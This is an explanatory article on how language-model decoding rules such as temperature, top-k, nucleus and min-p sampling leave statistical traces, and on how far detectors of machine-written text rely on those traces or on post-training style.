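# Decoding Artifacts as Unintended Fingerprints of Machine-Generated Text

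## How a language model turns probabilities into text

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, compute a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next in a text. A separate procedure, the decoding rule, picks one of these candidates and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Each rule favours some words and suppresses others in its own way, so the same model can write very differently under two different rules. The unintended statistical traces this leaves in the text are called decoding artifacts, and they may help show whether a machine wrote it.

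### Tokens, scores and the softmax

Language models process and generate text as tokens, each a whole word or part of one. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann et al., 2019) used a vocabulary of roughly 250,000 tokens, which included most common words whole and let the model build rare ones from pieces. Many models have much smaller vocabularies.

Given the text so far, the last layer of the network gives each token i a score zᵢ, also called a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

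pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 1, giving the next-token distribution. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it.

Suppose a toy model has five tokens and must continue "Tomorrow will be". Its scores are 3.31 for *sunny*, 2.61 for *cold*, 2.10 for *wet*, 1.34 for *mild* and 0.49 for *loud*. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03.

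The obvious way to continue is to draw a token at random with exactly these probabilities, which researchers call ancestral or pure sampling. However, this sometimes picks an unsuitable token such as *loud*. An exponential is never zero, so the softmax has to give some probability even to unrealistic continuations, as *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) explains. If the risk of such a token were 3% at every step, a passage of 100 tokens would avoid them all only about 5% of the time. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that pure sampling from OpenAI's GPT-2 gave incoherent text. They blamed an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of individually improbable tokens that together receive too much probability. Most decoding rules are ways of dealing with this tail.

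### Greedy decoding and temperature

Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest pᵢ, here *sunny*. The same prompt should therefore always give the same text, but Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* warns of a small amount of variation even then.

Temperature is a gentler adjustment. It divides every score by a number T before the softmax:

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

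This is equivalent to raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so the five probabilities become 0.25, 0.0625, 0.0225, 0.0049 and 0.0009. Dividing by their sum, 0.3408, raises the probability of *sunny* from 0.50 to about 0.73. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, and as T approaches zero the method approaches greedy decoding. Every token remains possible at any temperature above zero, so *loud* still has a chance of about 0.3% at T = 0.5.

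### Truncation

Truncation does make tokens impossible. At each step the rule selects an allowed set A, gives every token outside it a probability of zero, and rescales the rest:

p′ᵢ = pᵢ / Σⱼ∈A pⱼ if i is in A, and 0 otherwise

Truncation rules differ only in how they select A. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. With k = 2 the toy model can say only *sunny* or *cold*, with probabilities 0.50/0.75 = 0.67 and 0.25/0.75 = 0.33. Holtzman and colleagues objected that no single k suits every context, because sometimes hundreds of words would be reasonable and sometimes only one. Their alternative, nucleus or top-p sampling, lets the size of the set vary:

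A = the smallest set of top-ranked tokens with Σᵢ∈A pᵢ ≥ p

With p = 0.9 the toy model keeps three tokens, since 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.15 reaches 0.90.

Nucleus sampling can be too strict when one token has most of the probability. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) gives the example of the prompt "My name", after which GPT-2 assigns *is* a probability of 0.96. Sampling at p = 0.95 then excludes every other token, including *was*, which would also be good English. It can exclude a word with a probability of 4% this way, which is high for a vocabulary of 50,000.

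Their remedy is a probability floor, which judges each token by its own probability. The simplest version, epsilon sampling, uses a constant floor:

A = {i : pᵢ > ε}

A typical ε is tiny, for instance 0.0003. A constant floor has the opposite weakness. After the single word "The", thousands of continuations are plausible and nearly all have low probabilities, so ε would have to be impractically small to admit them. Eta sampling therefore lowers the floor when the distribution is spread out. It measures the spread by the entropy H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ, the average surprise of the next token:

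A = {i : pᵢ > η}, where η = min(ε, √ε · exp(−H))

Min-p sampling ties the floor to the leading token instead:

A = {i : pᵢ ≥ p_base · maxⱼ pⱼ}

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) recommends a p_base between 0.05 and 0.1. With a p_base of 0.1, the floor in the toy example is 0.05, which removes only *loud*.

Locally typical sampling starts from a different idea of what good text looks like. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, illustrate it with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The single most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, yet anyone who saw it would be astonished. The likeliest text may be just as unrepresentative of what people write. They propose that each word in natural text carries roughly the amount of surprise one would expect in its context. The surprise of a token is −ln pᵢ and its expected value is H,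 so the rule ranks tokens by

|H + ln pᵢ|, smallest first

and takes them in that order until their probabilities add up to at least τ. In the toy example H is 1.27. The surprise of *cold*, 1.39, lies closest to it, while that of *sunny* is 0.69. With τ = 0.2, a value that Meister and colleagues tried for stories, the rule keeps *cold* alone and forbids the most probable token. With τ = 0.9 it keeps the same three tokens as nucleus sampling.

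Hewitt and colleagues offer a possible theoretical explanation for why discarding the tail helps. They treat a model's output as a mixture of the true distribution of language and a nearly uniform one. The uniform part is a hedge, because training heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to a word that then occurs. If this is right, any token above a small probability threshold must come from the true distribution, and truncation removes the hedge. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that cutting at a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has some true probability. However, truncation can still exclude words that people do use, as the next section discusses.

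### The repetition penalty, and rules in combination

Keskar and colleagues wanted the accuracy of greedy decoding without its tendency to loop. Asked for the capital of Australia, a good model ranks Canberra first but gives Sydney and Melbourne some probability too, so sampling will sometimes produce a wrong answer that the model's own ranking would have avoided. Their repetition penalty keeps near-greedy choice and divides the score of any token that has already appeared by a constant θ:

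pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/(T·θᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/(T·θⱼ)), with θᵢ = θ if token i has appeared, and 1 otherwise

They found that a θ of about 1.2 gave a good balance. If *sunny* has already occurred, dividing its score by 1.2 lowers the score from 3.31 to 2.76 and the word's probability from 0.50 to 0.37. Division lowers only positive scores. It raises negative scores towards zero, so software has to multiply negative scores by θ instead.

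The table gives the toy distribution under each kind of rule. A dash marks a token that the rule can never produce.

| Rule | sunny | cold | wet | mild | loud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Greedy | 1 | – | – | – | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | – | – | – |
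| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.17 | – | – |
| Min-p, p_base = 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.07 | – |
| Locally typical, τ = 0.2 | – | 1 | – | – | – |
| Repetition penalty 1.2 on *sunny* | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Real systems combine these rules. *LZ Penalty* (2025) describes an industry-standard sampler that accepts a temperature, a top-k, a top-p and a repetition or frequency penalty together. One rule can change the effect of another. If temperature 0.5 is applied first, *sunny* and *cold* have a combined probability of 0.92, so nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 keeps two tokens instead of the earlier three.

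### Beam search

All of these rules decide one token at a time and never look ahead. Beam search looks for a whole sequence with a high total score,

Σₜ ln P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

There are too many possible sequences to check them all, so beam search keeps a fixed number b of partial texts, extends each by every possible token, and keeps the b most probable results. Suppose *sunny* has a probability of 0.50 and *cold* has 0.25, and the most probable next token has a probability of 0.3 after *sunny* and 0.9 after *cold*. Greedy decoding chooses *sunny* and produces a two-token text with probability 0.50 × 0.3 = 0.15. Beam search with b = 2 also keeps *cold* and finds a text with probability 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225.

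For years, beam search was the usual choice for translation and summarisation, where the input limits what the output can be. It works badly for stories and other open-ended text, where Holtzman and colleagues got endless repetition from it. Meister and colleagues cite translation experiments in which the most probable output was usually the empty string.

### Base models, post-training and who sets the rule

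Training also influences the finished text, because it shapes the probabilities that decoding uses. A base model is trained only to give high probability to each actual next token in a large collection of documents. Developers then turn it into an assistant by post-training. This usually includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good responses, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well with human raters or automatic checks. Post-training changes the next-token distribution before any decoding rule is applied. Training and decoding can also substitute for each other. According to *LZ Penalty*, recent chat models are trained well enough that they largely don't need a repetition penalty, even under greedy decoding.

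Users of the leading commercial models have also lost most of their control over decoding. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove temperature, top-p and requests for token probabilities whenever the model reasons before answering, and GPT-6 Astra offers no way to turn reasoning off. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists temperature, top-p and top-k as deprecated, and the earlier Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores any custom values for them, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, reports that Anthropic dropped the same three settings with Claude Opus 4.7. The provider now sets the rule for turning probabilities into tokens, and outsiders generally cannot see it. People who run downloadable models on their own machines keep all the controls.

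### Likelihood, perplexity and detectors

A model can score a text as well as generate one. Feed it the text, read off the probability it gave to each actual token, and add up the logarithms: the sum is the text's log-likelihood. Longer texts have lower sums, so researchers usually average over the n tokens and report the perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σₜ ln P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁))

Three tokens with probabilities 0.50, 0.25 and 0.07 have a perplexity of about 4.9, meaning that the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 4.9 equally likely tokens. A text whose every token had a probability of 0.50 would have a perplexity of 2. Most decoding rules favour probable tokens, so low perplexity is a natural reason to suspect machine authorship.

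Some detectors compute a score from a model's probabilities and need no labelled examples, though the scoring model is often not the one that wrote the text. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, note that the best of these methods rely on the assumption that human writing is more surprising than machine writing. Other detectors are classifiers trained on texts labelled human or machine. They often exceed 99% accuracy on text like their training data. Gallé, Rozen and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised and Distributional Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, considered that test unrealistic because an adversary can retrain the model or change the sampling. They instead searched large collections of documents for strings that recur too often, a signal that can't be seen in any single document.

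The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen machine-generated text higher than a randomly chosen human-written one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value near 0 means that the detector's scores separate the two kinds of text almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction.

AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but anyone who acts on a detector's output has to choose one. Many studies therefore fix the false-positive rate (the share of human texts wrongly flagged), often at 1%, and report the detection rate (the share of machine texts caught). Two detectors with the same AUROC can have very different detection rates at the same false-positive rate. A detector that scores half of all machine texts above every human text and cannot tell the other half from human writing has an AUROC of 0.75, and it catches about half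 of the machine texts at a 1% false-positive rate. If instead the human and machine scores form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, a detector with the same AUROC catches less than 9%. Even a 1% false-positive rate can harm many students. Among 10,000 human essays and 500 machine ones, a detector that catches 60% of machine texts at that rate flags 300 machine essays and 100 essays that students wrote themselves.

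### Artifacts, watermarks and three views

A decoding artifact is an unintended trace left by a decoding rule that was chosen to produce better text. A watermark is a statistical mark that a provider adds on purpose so that someone who holds the key can find it later.

Researchers disagree about where the evidence of machine authorship comes from and how reliable it is. Some argue that decoding itself makes machine text detectable, because truncation and similar rules leave out words that people use. Others argue that detectors mostly pick up the recognisable assistant style that post-training produces, and that decoding plays a smaller part. A third group argues that accidental traces of either kind are too fragile to establish where a text came from, and that doing so reliably requires deliberate marks.

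## The view that decoding itself leaves the trace

The argument that decoding makes machine text detectable is clearest in an idealised case. If a model's probabilities matched human usage exactly and the software sampled from them unchanged, the output would have the same statistics as human writing, and no detector could do better than guessing. If the software instead excluded the least likely words at each step, those making up the last 5% of the probability, the same model's text would become detectable because people would still use the excluded words.

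### How each rule changes the text

Holtzman and colleagues measured how far text generated under each decoding rule departs from human writing. They prompted the 762-million-parameter GPT-2 with the openings of web documents, each at most 40 tokens long, and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens under each rule. The table compares these with human text on four measures. The first is the share of texts that end by repeating a phrase at least three times. They computed the second, perplexity, with GPT-2 itself. Self-BLEU measures how much each text's phrases overlap with those of the other texts, so a lower score means more variety. The Zipf coefficient describes how steeply frequency falls from the most common word to rarer ones.

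| Source of text | Texts ending in a loop | Perplexity | Self-BLEU | Zipf coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.7% | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Beam search, b = 16 | 28.9% | 1.48 | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.9% | 3.48 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.8% | 6.88 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.7% | 10.25 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0.4% | 13.13 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
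| Pure sampling | 0.2% | 22.73 | 0.28 | 0.93 |
| Human | 0.3% | 12.38 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

Greedy decoding and beam search produce text that is far too probable, with a perplexity of about 1.5 compared with about 12 for human text. Almost three-quarters of the greedy texts end in a loop, because each time a phrase occurs, GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to it occurring again. This held for the vast majority of phrases tested, even random ones. Wider beams loop less, but largely because their texts are shorter.

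People rarely use highly probable words for long before choosing a less expected, more informative one. Holtzman and colleagues suggested that this is inherent in communication, because speakers avoid stating the obvious. They therefore doubted that larger models would solve the problem if they were still trained to predict one word at a time.

Lower temperatures and small values of k have similar but milder effects. A temperature of 0.9 cuts perplexity from 22.73 to 10.25, slightly below the human level, and makes the texts more alike. Combining k = 40 with a temperature of 0.7, a common choice at the time, lowers perplexity to 3.48 and causes about 9% of texts to get stuck repeating themselves.

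Pure sampling errs in the opposite direction, producing text with nearly twice the perplexity of human text. Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, attribute this to the model's training, which includes only contexts that people wrote. Once the model samples an odd word, it has to continue from an unfamiliar context, so its predictions get worse, and the text drifts further from human writing as it goes on. Zellers and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, observed this in Grover, their model for writing news articles. A detector that looked only for low perplexity would therefore tend to mistake purely sampled text for human writing.

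Nucleus sampling comes closest to the human figures overall, yet its output can still be easy to detect. Holtzman and colleagues also used HUSE, a score based on how well a classifier can separate human from machine text using the text's probability and human ratings of how typical it looks. Top-k and nucleus sampling at first scored nearly 0, the worst possible result, although people liked the texts. Under a truncated rule, a human text has a probability of zero if it contains even one excluded word, so the classifier could easily tell the two apart. To get a usable score, the researchers had to mix 10% of the original distribution back in, and nucleus sampling then scored 0.97 out of 1.

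Pillutla and colleagues distinguish two ways a generator can differ from human writers. It can produce text that people would not write, or fail to produce text that they would. Truncation reduces the first kind of error and increases the second.

### Why truncation persists

Developers accept the second error because the first is so damaging. Hewitt and colleagues illustrate the damage with a much simpler model, which predicts each word from the four before it by counting phrases in a collection of texts. Its output is locally coherent, but when they blended its probabilities with a uniform distribution over all words, the text turned to nonsense as soon as a stray word came up, because none of the phrases the model had counted contained that word.

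The proof by Finlayson and colleagues that a cutoff can prevent such errors rests on the fact that probabilities add up to 1. Write p̂ᵢ for the model's probability of token i and p*ᵢ for its true probability. Suppose the model never gives any token less than a fraction e^(−δ) of its true probability. Then the other tokens together must take up at least e^(−δ)(1 − p*ᵢ), which limits what is left for token i:

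p̂ᵢ ≤ 1 − e^(−δ)(1 − p*ᵢ)

For a token that could never occur, p*ᵢ is zero and the limit is 1 − e^(−δ). If the fraction e^(−δ) is 0.99, the model gives no impossible token a probability above 0.01, so a rule that samples only tokens above 0.01 never produces one. But the rule also discards every valid token that the model gives a probability below 0.01. No cutoff can avoid such losses, because when a model ranks a bad token above a good one, any cutoff that removes the bad token also removes the good one.

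Finlayson and colleagues attribute some of these ranking errors to the network's architecture. The GPT-2 models they used summarise the preceding text in roughly 700 to 1,200 numbers and derive tens of thousands of token probabilities from them, so there are many distributions the models cannot produce. This limitation is known as the softmax bottleneck. The researchers designed a sampler that accounts for it and can keep a good word while rejecting a more probable bad one. The sampler beat ordinary cutoffs at restrictive settings, but human judges preferred it only narrowly, by 43% to 38% in one comparison, and it took about 0.1 seconds per token even after heavy approximation. They suggest that developers may have seen little need to remove the bottleneck because truncation already hides its effects and takes almost no computation.

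### The first detectors

Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019), in *GLTR*, built a detection tool on the assumption that text generators favour highly ranked words. The tool runs a text through a language model and colours each word by its rank among the model's predictions: green for the top 10, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for anything lower. A passage from GPT-2 was almost entirely green and yellow, while a newspaper article and a scientific abstract contained far more red and purple.

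To test this, the researchers collected 50 articles from each of six sources. The machine texts came from GPT-2 at a temperature of 0.7, GPT-2 with k = 40, and Heliograf, the *Washington Post*'s automated reporting system. The human texts came from children's books, the *New York Times* and scientific abstracts. A classifier that used only the share of words in each colour reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.63 for one that used the words themselves. The human writers chose words outside GPT-2's top 100 predictions 2.41 times as often as the machines did. Seeing the colours also raised the accuracy of 35 students from 54%, barely better than guessing, to 72%.

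Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, got much weaker results with the same four rank groups, an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.56. They attributed the difference to genre. Their human texts came from the same kind of web pages as GPT-2's training data, whereas a children's book may look unusual to GPT-2 for reasons unrelated to human authorship. But genre can't fully explain the result for top-k sampling. With k = 40, every token in a generated text should be among the generating model's 40 top-ranked choices, while human texts regularly contain lower-ranked tokens, so the rank counts should have separated the two almost perfectly. The paper does not explain why they didn't.

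Their main experiment used a stronger detector. For each of three decoding rules, they collected up to 250,000 texts from the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 and as many from the web, then fine-tuned the language model BERT as a classifier on each set. University students judged a smaller selection after working through ten examples. The table gives the results for 192-token texts, each beginning with one word of human text.

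| Rule | Classifier accuracy | Classifier AUROC | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | 88% | 0.99 | 64% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.96 | 81% | 0.89 | 77% |
| Pure sampling | 79% | 0.92 | 71% |

The student figures are rough because they come from only 50 machine texts per decoding rule. Even so, text from top-k sampling was the hardest for people to recognise and the easiest for the classifier.

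Ippolito and colleagues argue that this happens because people and classifiers rely on different evidence. Readers notice contradictions and strange phrases, which often begin with an improbable word. Top-k sampling removes most such words, and with them the mistakes that readers would catch. It also makes common words too frequent, which readers hardly notice but a classifier can easily measure. For the first token that GPT-2 generated in each text, the researchers found that 500 different tokens accounted for 80% of the choices under top-k sampling, compared with at least 1,100 for human writing and the other two rules. Developers who adjust a decoding rule until its output satisfies readers may therefore make that output easier for classifiers to detect.

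Another result supports the view that detectors respond to the decoding rule. A classifier trained on top-k text correctly identified 90% of new examples produced by top-k sampling, but only 44% of those produced by pure sampling, which is worse than guessing. The underlying model was the same, so the classifier must have relied on something specific to the decoding rule. A classifier trained on nucleus-sampled text was more consistent, with 78% to 81% accuracy on text from all three methods (top-k, pure and nucleus sampling).

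Pure sampling is harder to explain this way because it changes none of the model's probabilities, yet the classifier still recognised 79% of texts correctly. The model's own errors evidently leave a trace too. Zellers and colleagues found that Grover's articles were hardest to detect when p was between about 0.94 and 0.98. A higher p let through more of the model's mistakes, while a lower one made the missing words more noticeable.

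They also found that a detector works best when it resembles the generator. On articles from the largest Grover model, a 355-million-parameter Grover detector reached about 80% accuracy, compared with 68% for a BERT detector of similar size that they had adapted to news. Their explanation is that a detector can detect the absence of words to which the generator assigned low probability only if it can identify those words.

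### Which human words the rules exclude

These early experiments started from machine text and asked how it differed. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, started from human text and asked how much of it a machine could have written. They ran human passages through a model and checked at each step whether the writer's actual token xₜ was in the set Aₜ that the decoding rule would have allowed. The exclusion rate is the share of tokens that were not:

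exclusion rate = (1/T) Σₜ 1[xₜ ∉ Aₜ]

Here T is the number of tokens, and the bracket counts 1 if the token falls outside the set and 0 if it doesn't.

The following exclusion rates are averages over five open models, from GPT2-XL to Falcon2-11B, and over fiction, Wikipedia articles and news. Top-k sampling excluded 18% of the tokens in human-written text at k = 10 and 8% at k = 50. Nucleus sampling excluded 8% at p = 0.9 and 4% at p = 0.95. Greedy decoding, which is the same as k = 1, would have excluded about half.

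Most human choices are quite predictable. The median rank of a human token was between 1 and 2, depending on the genre, but the mean was between 50 and 155 because a minority of tokens were very far down the model's list. Some of the texts were probably in the models' training data, which would make them look more predictable than new writing and make the measured exclusion rates too low. As a check, the researchers tested a news report from January 2026, after all the models had been trained. At k = 10, GPT2-XL excluded 25% of the report's tokens and Qwen2-7B excluded 15%. These rates are roughly in line with those for the other news texts, but one passage is weak evidence.

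Top-k sampling excludes content words more often than function words such as *the* and *of*. In a separate analysis of 600 passages with three smaller GPT-2 models, k = 10 excluded 42% of the tokens in content words and 12% of those in function words. The rate was higher for adverbs (55%), verbs (53%) and adjectives (52%) than for nouns (35%). Larger models excluded somewhat fewer tokens, but the rate for content words stayed between 3.3 and 3.8 times the rate for function words in every combination of model and genre.

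The exclusion rate was also close to the share of probability that the rule removed. In that analysis, top-k sampling at k = 10 kept 82% of the models' probability on average and excluded 19% of human tokens, so people used the discarded words about as often as the models predicted. This implies that better prediction alone would not solve the problem. Even with a perfectly accurate model, a decoding rule that removed 18% of the probability would still exclude a good part of what people write.

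### Detection from two measurements

Garcés Arias and colleagues then tested whether such losses make text detectable. They generated 1.86 million texts with six open models and 59 decoding settings, and compared them with 5,261 human texts. The settings covered beam search, temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling, and contrastive search, which picks from the top k tokens while penalising repetition.

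Their classifiers used only two measurements of each text. One was predictability, the average log-probability of its tokens according to a separate model, OPT-2.7B. The other was lexical diversity, which compares the number of different two-, three- and four-token sequences with the total number:

diversity = 100 · Πₙ₌₂⁴ (unique n-grams / total n-grams)

A text scores 84 (100 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98) if 90% of its two-token sequences, 95% of its three-token sequences and 98% of its four-token sequences are unique. Human texts averaged 94.

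These two numbers alone gave a mean AUROC of about 0.97. Beam search was the easiest to detect at 0.997, followed by contrastive search at 0.981, temperature at 0.957, nucleus sampling at 0.956 and top-k at 0.948. Looser settings usually made detection harder. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.95 lowered the AUROC from 0.978 to 0.935, and raising k from 1 to 15 lowered it from 0.988 to 0.924. But at k = 50 it rose back to 0.955, so a lower exclusion rate did not always make text harder to detect. Dubois and colleagues also found that small changes to the settings can sharply alter a detector's accuracy.

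The overall average needs careful interpretation because 35 of the 59 settings use contrastive search and another six use beam search. Some individual results were barely better than guessing, including an AUROC of 0.53 for one version of contrastive search and about the same for Falcon 2 at a temperature of 1. The researchers also found no significant correlation, across 300 texts rated by people, between quality and the classifier's estimate of how likely it was that a machine wrote the text.

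Perhaps the most striking result is that detectors transfer between models. A classifier trained only on text from GPT2-XL, released in 2019, reached a mean AUROC of 0.949 on five newer models. Classifiers trained on the newer models did practically the same, with a mean of 0.950. If detectors depended mainly on features specific to individual models, this transfer should have failed. A shared effect of decoding explains it well, since the same rules restrict every model in a similar way. But two such coarse measurements are not enough to identify the cause. Repetition lowers any model's diversity score, and the researchers say they have not separated its effects from those of excluded words.

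### How strong the evidence is in a single text

The exclusion rate can also be used to estimate how much evidence a missing tail provides. Zellers and colleagues gave an early form of the argument. A document generated by nucleus sampling always stays inside the nucleus. If each human token falls inside it with probability p, a human document of n tokens stays inside with probability pⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as the document gets longer.

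An analysis by Garcés Arias and colleagues, which gave each model the original prompt as context, found that 4.7% of human tokens fell outside the nucleus at p = 0.95. The chance that 100 human tokens all stay inside it is then 0.953¹⁰⁰, or about 0.8%. For unedited machine text the chance is 100%, so finding no token outside the nucleus favours machine authorship by about 120 to 1. The ratio would be only 11 to 1 for a passage of 50 tokens, but about 15,000 to 1 for 200.

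The calculation is sensitive to the rate. Without the prompt-conditioned analysis, the researchers estimated a rate of 3.9%, which would reduce the ratio from 120:1 to about 53:1.

In its strict form, the test is also brittle, because a single token outside the nucleus would prove that the machine did not write the text. In practice someone may have changed a few words. Suppose that edits put a fraction q of the machine's tokens outside the nucleus, compared with a fraction h for human text. If m of n tokens are outside, the likelihood ratio is

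LR = (q/h)ᵐ · ((1 − q)/(1 − h))ⁿ⁻ᵐ

With q = 1% and h = 4.7%, one outside token in 100 favours the machine by about 9 to 1. Two favour it by about 2 to 1, and three favour a human author. Allowing for edits also weakens the evidence from a passage with no outside tokens, from 120 to 1 to about 45 to 1, because an edited machine text would usually contain at least one.

The odds that a machine wrote the text depend both on these ratios and on how common machine texts are. In the earlier example of 10,000 human essays and 500 machine ones, the odds start at 20 to 1 in favour of a human. A ratio of 120 to 1 changes them to 6 to 1 in favour of a machine, while a ratio of 9 to 1 still leaves a human author about twice as likely as a machine.

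The example assumes that the examiner knows the model, the decoding rule and the prompt. Without them, the examiner cannot reconstruct which tokens were allowed at each step. A different model will allow different tokens, and a hidden instruction at the start of a conversation can change every probability that follows.

It also assumes that tokens fall outside the nucleus independently and at the same rate for all human writers. Garcés Arias and colleagues warn that exclusions can depend on one another, so the average rate does not determine how often a whole passage stays inside. If half of all human texts were formulaic, with an exclusion rate of 1%, and the other half had a rate of 8.4%, the average would still be 4.7%, but about 18% of human passages of 100 tokens would stay inside the nucleus, nearly all of them formulaic. A clean passage would then favor machine generation by only 5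 or 6 to 1, instead of 120 to 1, and people who write predictably would be the most likely to be falsely accused.

### What happens when a rule excludes fewer words

If excluded words cause detectability, a rule that keeps more of them should produce text that is harder to detect. Garcés Arias and colleagues tested this with epsilon and eta sampling, which use probability floors and can keep more words where writers have the most freedom. For Falcon2-11B, nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 allowed 53 tokens per step on average and excluded 10.1% of human choices, while one epsilon setting allowed only 39 tokens and excluded 6.2%. In all five models, floor rules reduced exclusion by 23% to 38% while allowing fewer candidates on average. Locally typical sampling brought no such improvement over nucleus sampling, and at τ = 0.2 it excluded 55% of human tokens.

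The researchers then generated new texts from all 5,261 prompts with Qwen2-7B and GPT2-XL. The table shows how the AUROC changed compared with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, which excluded 9.2% of human tokens in both models. Each cell gives the change for a random forest classifier, then for a logistic regression classifier. Negative numbers mean the text became harder to detect.

| Rule | Qwen2-7B: exclusion | Qwen2-7B: change in AUROC | GPT2-XL: exclusion | GPT2-XL: change in AUROC |
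|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon, ε = 0.0003 | 4.1% | −0.139 / −0.163 | 6.1% | +0.011 / −0.105 |
| Eta, ε = 0.0009 | 5.3% | −0.113 / −0.103 | 7.0% | −0.030 / −0.061 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.0009 | 6.5% | −0.066 / −0.051 | 9.7% | +0.075 / +0.078 |
| Eta, ε = 0.002 | 6.9% | −0.046 / −0.039 | 8.9% | +0.028 / +0.026 |
| Locally typical, τ = 0.9 | 9.2% | −0.002 / −0.003 | 9.2% | −0.006 / −0.006 |

For Qwen2-7B, text was harder to detect when the rule excluded fewer human words, as predicted and without exception. The results for GPT2-XL were mixed. The mildest epsilon setting cut exclusion by a third, but this made the text slightly easier to detect with the random forest and considerably harder with logistic regression. This is possibly because GPT2-XL is the weaker model, so readmitting its improbable words brings back more mistakes along with the good choices. The experiment cannot settle this because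 nobody rated the quality of the texts.

Even the best floor settings left 4% to 5% of human tokens unreachable on average. By the same calculation, an exclusion rate of 4.2% would still give a clean 100-token passage a likelihood ratio of about 73 to 1.

### How far the results extend

All this evidence comes from short English texts. Garcés Arias and colleagues used at most 256 tokens from three genres, and their newest models are several generations behind the current leaders. Their main experiment also inherited default settings from the generation software, and these could add unlisted truncation. For instance, a text labelled "temperature 1" may also have gone through a top-k filter. This makes it hard to attribute a difference between two models, or between two rules, to the labelled setting. Human and machine continuations of the same prompt could also be split between the training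 and test data, although the transfer experiments avoided this.

High detection scores can also have much more mundane causes. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) examined ten collections of scientific documents on which detectors appear almost perfect. In several of them, the human texts had kept the line breaks of the original PDF files, while each machine text was one continuous block. On three of the collections, a simple classifier that used only superficial features beat every detector they evaluated. Re-wrapping the lines of machine-written abstracts, without changing a word, reversed 20% to 27% of one public detector's correct decisions.

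The two measurements Garcés Arias and colleagues use do not capture layout directly. However, their Wikipedia articles come from WikiText, which contains unusual markup, such as "@-@" for a hyphen, that could affect how predictable a text appears.

They also tested two commercial models, GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and obtained an AUROC above 0.98 for both. This appears to extend the argument to the assistants people use, but the high scores could come from decoding, from post-training or from both. The companies had put both models through extensive post-training, and the researchers could neither control the decoding settings nor compare the models with versions that had not had that training.

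## The view that detectors read post-training instead

Decoding and post-training both shape the text of commercial assistants, so high detection scores on that text don't show which one detectors respond to. A cleaner comparison keeps the decoding rule fixed and changes only the training. Some developers of downloadable models make this possible by releasing a base model alongside the assistant they built from it. If detectors respond to decoding, they should flag text from both models about equally often. If they flag only the assistant's text, they must be relying on evidence from post-training.

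### One decoding rule, two kinds of model

In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram. They took 256 human passages and 256 AI-generated ones from RAID and MAGE, two public collections of human and machine text, and kept only the first sentence of each. The passages came from scientific abstracts, books, news, Wikipedia and similar prose. Base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B then continued each sentence once. The researchers gave the detectors only the continuation and recorded each detector's estimate of the probability that a human wrote it. The table shows the average estimates for Llama-3-8B's continuations of the human-written sentences.

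| Detector | Base model | Instruction-tuned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 96.7% | 30.3% | 66.4 points |
| Pangram | 98.8% | 17.1% | 81.7 points |

The gaps were similar for Qwen3-8B and after AI-written openings.

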